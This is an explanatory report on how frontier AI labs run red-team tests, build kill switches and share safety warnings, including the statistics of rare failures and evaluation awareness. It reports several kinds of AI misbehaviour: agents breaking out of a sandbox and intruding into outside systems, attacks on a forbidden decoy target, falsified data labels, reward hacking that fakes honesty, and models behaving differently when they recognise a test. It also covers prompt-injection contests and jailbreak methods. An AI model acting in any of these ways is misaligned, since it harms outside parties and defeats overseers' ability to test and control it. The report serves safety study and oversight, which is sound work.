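# Internal Red Teams, Kill Switches and Shared Safety Forums at Frontier AI Labs

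## What red teams, kill switches and safety forums are

Red teams, kill switches and safety forums are three kinds of safeguard against harm from advanced AI systems. A red team tries to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers learn of a weakness before somebody else exploits it. A kill switch is any mechanism for stopping an AI system quickly, which can mean anything from ending one session to cutting the power to a whole data centre. A safety forum is a channel for competing companies to warn one another about dangers they have found.

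Frontier labs are the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, makes Gemini. All three have internal red teams, staff whose job is to attack their employer's models and protections.

### How a lab builds and releases a model

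A frontier model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which at first encode nothing useful. In the first phase of training, engineers run large amounts of text through the model, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of what comes next. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model, because anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run it, including someone who stole the weights.

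Developers next refine the model for particular kinds of work, a phase called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly come from this phase. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more common. A stretch of this training is called an RL run.

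RL runs matter for safety because the model acts during them. RL rewards a model for its attempts at tasks, so the lab has to perform inference (running a model to produce outputs) during training. The model often works as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as code or a browser. Labs therefore confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside. If the sandbox has a hole, the model can reach other people's computers before it is fully trained or released to customers. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under test intruded into the systems of the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

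The lab tests the model before release. Some tests are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Red teaming is more open-ended, with people or other models improvising, often to find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. What the lab does with the results depends on its safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The lab then describes the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, a report released with the model.

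Staff can use a model before the public does, which gives a lab another chance to find problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. In limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI concluded that tests before release must be combined with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back. This is OpenAI's own account and has no outside check, but a lab has little to gain from inventing a failure of its own tests.

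When a lab releases a model, customers usually send requests to servers that the lab or a cloud partner controls, and the weights stay on those servers. The lab can monitor the traffic, for instance with software that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous or disallowed behaviour (chain-of-thought monitoring). It can also cut off a user or withdraw the model. Some developers publish the weights instead, and after that they cannot recall them. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gave an early warning that if developers openly release sufficiently capable models, bad actors could adapt the weights and extract harmful biological capabilities.

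Any one of these checks can miss a fault. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", which means combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

### What counts as a kill switch

The idea of a kill switch comes from heavy industry, where refineries and chemical plants have standard emergency systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University policy group, start from this model in *AI Kill Switches* (2026). They define a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event.

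AI has no single kill switch like the one a factory can have. Somebody can intervene at the level of the chip, the data centre, the network or the software, and the party with technical control at that level may not be the company that made the model. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or all of them. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that broader actions may cause more collateral disruption.

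How hard it is to shut down a model depends on where it is running. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, but that a global one is almost impossible. A lab knows which cable to pull when a model runs on its own servers, but nobody knows which one to pull for a copy that has escaped. Even a local shutdown takes some engineering when thousands of jobs share the same machines. OpenAI has built a central service that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026).

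Corrigibility is researchers' term for a system's disposition to let its operators correct it or switch it off. A factory press has no disposition to allow or resist this, so the industrial analogy doesn't help with a machine that might act to keep itself running.

### Why each safeguard needs the others

If a red team finds that a model will give useful help with a biological weapon, the finding protects nobody until someone with the authority and the technical means restricts the model or takes it down. Rival labs train similar models by similar methods, so their models may well have the same fault.

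Anthropic's first project of this kind, in 2023, went through most of that sequence. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model, using an interface without the monitoring that covered the public version. The model produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge infrequently in most areas but often in some, and there were signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic found that changes in training reduced the harmful outputs and that filters made it harder to collect the chain of correct facts an attacker would need. It put safeguards into its public model and briefed governments and other labs. The company published only an outline because the details were sensitive, so outsiders cannot check most of the findings.

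In that case a repair was enough. If the filters had failed, the remaining option would have been to withhold or withdraw the model, and a competitor that had not run a similar test would have continued without knowing about the problem.

Kill switches also depend on red teams and on warnings shared between labs. Anyone who wants to stop a system has to know that something is wrong, where it is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. Feldgoise and colleagues put roughly these questions to policymakers. Red teams can answer some of them in advance, and so can a warning from another lab. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Vermeer worried that a company may have a working switch and not use it, because shutting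 a system down costs money and weakens its competitive position.

Labs also have a motive to withhold information from a safety forum, because a lab that reports a weakness tells its competitors about a flaw in its own product.

### Where the three practices came from

Red teaming began as a military exercise. In American simulations of the early 1960s, a "red" team played the Soviet Union and a "blue" team played the United States. Computer security practitioners later adopted the method. In June 1997, the National Security Agency played the attacker in a five-day Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, traces its spread from strategic planning to security and business, where its purpose widened to include challenging an organisation's assumptions.

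AI researchers came to red teaming late. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in the field knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The same paper criticises the work that followed as too narrow because testers looked for technical flaws in models and neglected what security practitioners had learned over decades. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of security red teaming, and argues that the two fields need each other because AI systems fail in ways that ordinary software does not.

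A lab can red-team both the model, to see what it will do, and the computer systems around it, to see whether they withstand attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI halted RL training for two weeks in 2026 on the latest models it planned to deploy, and spent the time hardening and red-teaming its research systems.

#### The White House commitments of July 2023

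Governments first got the labs to put such practices in writing on 21 July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. Under the first, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with attention to weapons risks, cyberattacks, tool use and a model's capacity to copy itself. Under the second, they promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. The third covered protecting unreleased model weights.

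Most of the companies already did internal red-teaming, as KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* noted. For the first time, all of them agreed to let outside experts test systems before release.

None of the eight points deals with stopping a model. Their scope was also narrower than it looks. Commitments that mention particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The detailed red-teaming regime covered only "major public releases", so it excluded models that a lab trained and used only in-house. That omission seemed minor in 2023 but seems more important now.

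#### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised work on best practices and safety research, and "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about risks among companies and governments. Researchers had worried that antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, might hinder such work. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* suggested that the White House's endorsement could ease that fear. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the member firms have since agreed to exchange information with one another on vulnerabilities,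 threats and worrying capabilities.

#### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, introduced a commitment to halting. The signatories included all three labs and, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) stressed, firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. They reaffirmed red-teaming and information sharing, and agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. OpenAI had already adopted one, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and pointed to it in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

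*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, sets out when a company commits to halt. The company sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and assesses whether a model has reached them. If one has, the company continues developing and deploying it only if it judges that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

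The company makes the decision at each of those steps. Governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but the text gives them no power to order a stop. It also sets no deadline for acting and does not require anyone to build the technical means of shutting down a running model.

The press called the agreement a kill switch. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) put "so-called" before the phrase and noted that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. SecurityWeek wrote that in extreme cases companies would have to "hit the kill switch". In the official press release, Bengio welcomed the commitment to "halt" dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it. "Halt" is a fair reading, because a company that kept its word would have to stop work on the model. But the signatories promised a decision, whereas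 a kill switch is a piece of equipment, and a lab can have either without the other.

### Why 2026 made the matter urgent

In June 2026 a government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline, and the Hugging Face incident followed in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was saying that kill switches may need to be mandatory, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-level access inside the labs.

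## How a red-team test of a frontier model is run and what its result proves

Embedded evaluators and kill switches are of little use unless somebody can tell when a model is dangerous, and labs rely heavily on red-team tests for that. A failed test is fairly easy to interpret, because the model did something harmful at least once under known conditions. A clean result is harder to interpret, because it depends on what the testers were looking for, how hard they tried, how many attempts they made, and whether the model behaved as it would have outside the test.

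### Four things a lab can test

People use "red teaming" and "evaluation" for quite different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* noted in December 2024 that evaluations differed substantially in their methods, purpose and terminology. Knowing what the testers are testing clears up much of the confusion.

A test of dangerous capability measures what a model can do without safeguards, such as whether it can troubleshoot a virology experiment as well as an expert, so a high score is a bad result. A test of resistance to misuse starts from the assumption that the model has the capability, and measures how hard it would be for a malicious user to reach it by getting past the model's refusals and the filters around it.

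To test whether a model misbehaves on its own, testers give it ordinary or difficult work, without asking for anything harmful, and watch whether it breaks rules to get the work done. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built such a test from extremely hard hacking puzzles, with a decoy nearby that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

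Labs also test the security of their own systems, including sandboxes, networks and storage for model weights. In these tests, the model may be the attacker's tool instead of the target. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges built on software like that in its internal systems. Astra solved 10 of them, and Sol solved one. The scores measure the models' skill, but OpenAI ran the test mainly to find where its first layer of defences needed hardening.

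A model that breaks rules on its own initiative doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories the labs have agreed to warn one another about, although the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives "model autonomy" as an example of a worrying capability.

### One exercise from start to finish

OpenAI's testing of Astra before its launch on 3 September 2026 shows the usual stages. The account is OpenAI's own, and the company left out details that might help attackers.

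Testers start by choosing a threat, because nobody can test whether a model is "safe" in general. For biology, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. Its cyber scenarios included the disruption of industrial control systems and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. Testers use a scenario to identify the steps that an attacker would find hard without help, which is where a model's help would matter. The scenario also limits the result, because a lab learns little about an expert designing a new pathogen from a test designed around a novice with a known one.

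The lab then decides which safeguards to leave on and how much the testers can see. These choices can greatly change the result. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters detected cyber requests and passed them to that older model. A reader who saw only Fable 5's score could judge how well the filters worked but not how skilled the model was without them.

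OpenAI ran many of its tests on Astra without the production filters, but ran its main jailbreak searches on the model and its safeguards together. Its own red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which customers cannot see. Four outside firms had "grey-box" access, a partial view that included which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. These conditions make the testers stronger than most real attackers, and a safety test should err in that direction.

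#### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by giving it suitable tools, instructions and time. It matters most in capability tests, because poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists proper elicitation as a condition for a valid finding, along with consistent protocols, baselines and an honest treatment of statistical uncertainty.

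OpenAI tried several elicitation methods on Astra and still called its results a lower bound on the model's capabilities. One test shows why, since it would have been recorded as a failure had it ended after a day. OpenAI had Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with experts supervising but giving no ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

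Safety training can also hide a capability. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to create biological threats, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability presumably lies between the two figures, and OpenAI used the higher one as a precaution.

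Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company worried about contamination, where test material appears in a model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than Sol on the new version.

#### Attacking by hand and by machine

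Human red-teamers can use their knowledge of a subject and think of attacks that nobody has tried. A virologist, for example, can recognise that a plausible answer would fail in the laboratory. But people are slow and expensive. In automated red teaming, another model attacks the target model, reads its replies and tries again, at a scale no human team could match. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated red teaming of Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under attack.

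OpenAI uses attacks by GPT-Red, its automated red-teamer, in training, so a good score against GPT-Red might mean only that Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks. The company therefore took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker model not used to produce the training data. It also ran adaptive attackers, which change their approach during a conversation in response to the model's replies. A fixed set allows a fair comparison between models but becomes outdated, whereas an adaptive attacker acts more like a determined human attacker.

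#### Grading, fixing and testing again

Someone then has to decide what counts as a failure. A program can easily check some outcomes. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, the model has to retrieve a secret that the system generates anew for each run, and a second model confirms that the first used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. Even simple right-or-wrong grading is sometimes wrong. Anthropic corrected a web-search score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better check found three more answers the model reached by unintended routes.

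Grading written answers takes judgement, and labs increasingly use models to do it. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a forum critique of Anthropic's methods, objects that the graders came largely from the same model family as the model they graded, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The concern is reasonable, but the critique does not claim that the model was unsafe.

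Jailbreaks also vary in severity. One that gets past the refusals but leaves the model too impaired to do the job is not much use to an attacker. OpenAI's process first assesses how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much of its ability the model retains.

After grading, the lab makes repairs. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. It also ran regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that earlier repairs still work, and tried systematic variations on those attacks, since a patch may block one version and miss similar ones. Neither the regression tests nor the variations revealed a serious problem.

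The four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The company may have applied a different standard to the jailbreaks it found itself, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, if it had relied on the outside firms alone, its testing would have turned up no jailbreak that met the criteria.

### A public competition and its numbers

Public competitions bring in attackers the lab did not choose. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI with $40,000 in prizes. The contest covered indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something an agent reads while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page.

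The contest attracted 464 participants, who attacked 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as shopping or healthcare in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. A successful attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a model graded the answer. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them differently for each participant, which made it hard for participants to jointly target a particular company.

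After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed in some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and the successes are 12.8% of those. Two labs could therefore report rates that differ fourfold for the same performance, depending on whether they divide by attempts or by submissions.

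The attackers had an advantage because they saw the whole conversation leading up to their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to one-shot attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in real use. A few skilled participants also had an outsized effect on the totals. The contest was not independent of the companies it tested, since labs sponsored it alongside the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors.

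The number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts until the contest ended, so the participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to exploit. The organisers have since repeated the contest with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026.

### What zero failures proves

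Suppose a model fails on any one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. It gets through one attempt safely with probability 1 − p, and through n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can try many times. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of automated indirect prompt injections, counted per query, which is a failure rate of 0.21%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts, and about an 88% chance in 1,000.

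The formula also puts an upper bound on the failure rate p after a clean test. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

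After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

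A test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, shows how easily a small sample can miss rare behavior. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Apollo ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the task only 100 times, which was enough to detect the behavior because Sol falsified labels in 36 of them. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing even one falsification.

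*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a method for predicting rare harmful outputs without millions of runs. For each test query, it estimates the probability that the model would produce the harmful output, even if the model didn't produce it in the test. It then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow as the sample gets larger, and extends the trend. A set of 1,000 queries can give a forecast for a deployment of 100,000. But the forecast can fail when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out. This makes the method less reliable against attackers, who look for unusual inputs.

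### Attackers who learn and runs that repeat

The 3/n rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, as it would if requests were drawn at random. An attacker learns from each attempt and tries something better, so their chance of success rises with practice, and a bound calculated from random or fixed prompts does not apply to them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that an earlier and larger Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025, drew about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants on 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 3% of attempts succeeded, but participants got every model to commit every kind of violation the organisers had set as a target. The organisers then turned the best attacks into a benchmark. Models failed on 20% to 60% of its targets with one attempt per target, and most models failed on nearly all of them with ten.

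A defence that never failed in testing may still fail later. Dziemian and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that got past defences whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for attackers. This is why some labs now report results for a given number of attempts. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, for example, a model passes at n attacks only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

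A less obvious problem is that runs can be correlated. If a model behaves well in 50 runs of the same scenario, testers learn a lot about that scenario but very little about others. Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size. When each scenario is run m times and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, n runs are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if ρ is 0.5, 1,000 runs made up of 20 scenarios with 50 repeats each are equivalent to about 39 independent runs. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is more than 7%, rather than the 0.3% it would be if all 1,000 were independent. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures.

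Failures in real use are correlated too. Some attack strategies in the indirect prompt injection contest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. So 3,000 failures in a million uses would probably come in clusters. A model could go for months without a serious failure and then fail thousands of times in a week after somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

Small changes in the set-up can matter just as much. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out, a rate about 30 times lower. A failure rate applies only to the exact conditions tested, and real users will write instructions that no tester thought of.

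### When the model recognises the test

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. This may not hold if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use, or it might behave worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

The simplest way to measure how often a model suspects an evaluation is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra made such remarks in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at its second-highest, where the older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7%. Rates vary widely between tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation.

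These counts miss every case in which a model recognises a test without writing it down. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

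Testers who count only a model's unprompted remarks about being tested may conclude that test awareness is falling when direct questions suggest it is rising. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified the test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

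There is also evidence that recognising a test causes models to behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning in a model's chain of thought changed how often it acted covertly. OpenAI and Apollo trained models to scheme less. The training made covert behaviour rarer but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

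#### What labs do about it

OpenAI's main response is to build tests from real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model write that turn using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. OpenAI then had another model pick the real version from pairs of real and simulated conversations. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

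The simulation was good but not perfect. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, although that traffic came from a mix of other models. After OpenAI excluded every case in which Astra or Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses any case in which a model recognized the test without putting that into words.

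Looking inside the model avoids that limitation. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements of Claude's internal activity consistent with test recognition in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but under 1% of real conversations. Li and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have also suppressed or amplified this kind of activity and found that safety-relevant behaviour shifted. A lab can use this technique to rerun a test with the recognition suppressed, but outsiders with access only to the model's public interface can't.

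The available measures do not always agree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that the company saw more spoken awareness than in its other recent models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic was confident that the Petri result was wrong.

Apollo tested Astra for only three days and found high rates of evaluation awareness. It therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

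## Internal red teams at Anthropic

Anthropic splits its testing among several teams. The Frontier Red Team investigates what powerful models could do in the wider world. Other staff test whether Claude misbehaves on its own initiative, whether its safeguards hold, and whether a new model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework.

### Who tests what

The Frontier Red Team continues work that Anthropic began with its biology project in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic listed the team's subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. That year the company entered Claude in hacking competitions designed mainly for people, where it often finished in the top quarter but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. Claude also ran a small automated shop in the office for about a month. Anthropic now lists national security instead of biosecurity among the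 team's subjects, although it still assesses how much new models could help someone make weapons. Much of the recent work is defensive, such as using Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries.

Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* describes a "small, focused" research team within its Policy organization. The team's priority for 2026 is AI systems that improve themselves and act with little supervision, especially those that can control physical equipment. Recruits build "model organisms", AI systems deliberately given a dangerous trait for study, and then build defensive agents to counter them. A second advertisement, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, covers slower dangers that might come from relying on AI throughout the economy. One sample project is a benchmark of a model's national-security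 capabilities.

On 11 March 2026, Anthropic moved the team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, along with the teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Jack Clark runs the institute as the company's head of public benefit. Sarah Heck heads the Public Policy team, which drafts proposals for lawmakers.

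Anthropic's alignment researchers study whether the model itself can be trusted. In March 2026 the Anthropic Alignment Science blog described "abstractive red-teaming", which searches for categories of user requests that reliably make a model act out of character, rather than for single trick prompts. The same group measures how easily a reader can tell its automated audits from real use.

Safeguards staff work on misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, defines their task as preventing dangerous use of Anthropic's models, both through its products and inside the company.

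### From a test result to a release decision

The third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dates from February 2026. A test result can feed into both the system card for a single model and the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from the company's models more generally. The Risk Report comes out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August edition ran to 186 pages.

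Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in numbered claims, one of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Test results are evidence for or against these claims, so a bad result weakens an argument but doesn't automatically stop a release. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

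As for who decides, a detailed account comes from the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, a few weeks before version 3 of the policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes four steps. A team called Takeoff Intel evaluated the model for specific capabilities. The Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised that work. The result went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "decides whatever he wants". The phrasing is unkind, but if the account is right, the testers advise and only Amodei can block a release from within the company. (A government can do it from outside, as the June order on Claude Fable 5 showed.)

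Advice of this kind carries most weight when test results are clear, and some no longer are. For Opus 4.6, by the same account, Anthropic's usual tests could not rule out the next threshold for autonomous research, and the company went ahead based on a survey of its employees. thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests are now "fully saturated", meaning that models score so near the top that the tests can't separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. The decision then depends on the judgement of people whose employer wants to release the model.

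Judgement can also make a company more cautious than its policy requires. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under version 3, and then limited its release to partners doing defensive security work. According to hugobowne's summary of the system card, Anthropic restricted access because of the model's cyber capabilities, and the RSP did not require it to. The company had also held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting its own staff use the model. So the clearest case of test results keeping a Claude model from the public depended on management's discretion, which could as easily lead to a release.

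Findings can stop work well before a release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, monitoring of the Mythos Preview RL run picked up signs of reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing the task. The model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to look honest. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before this behavior appeared. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments, the tasks and scoring procedures used in training, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults.

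### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September, shows the kinds of decisions the results now lead to.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. Its stated reason is that the model shares several weaknesses with Claude Mythos 5.1 that limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. *Claude Opus 4.8* says that version 3.3 of the RSP narrowed the threshold from a model that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons to one that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic's system card at the time called the change a clarification, while the commentary calls it a weakening. The commentary has the stronger argument, because a model could help a weapons team a good deal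 without replacing its top specialists. It is unknown whether Opus 5.5 would have met the older threshold, but it has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The cyber results had a more visible effect on the release. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic released it with filters set to block more than usual while the company works on reducing false alarms. The stricter setting blocks some legitimate requests but leaves a wider margin against jailbreaks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

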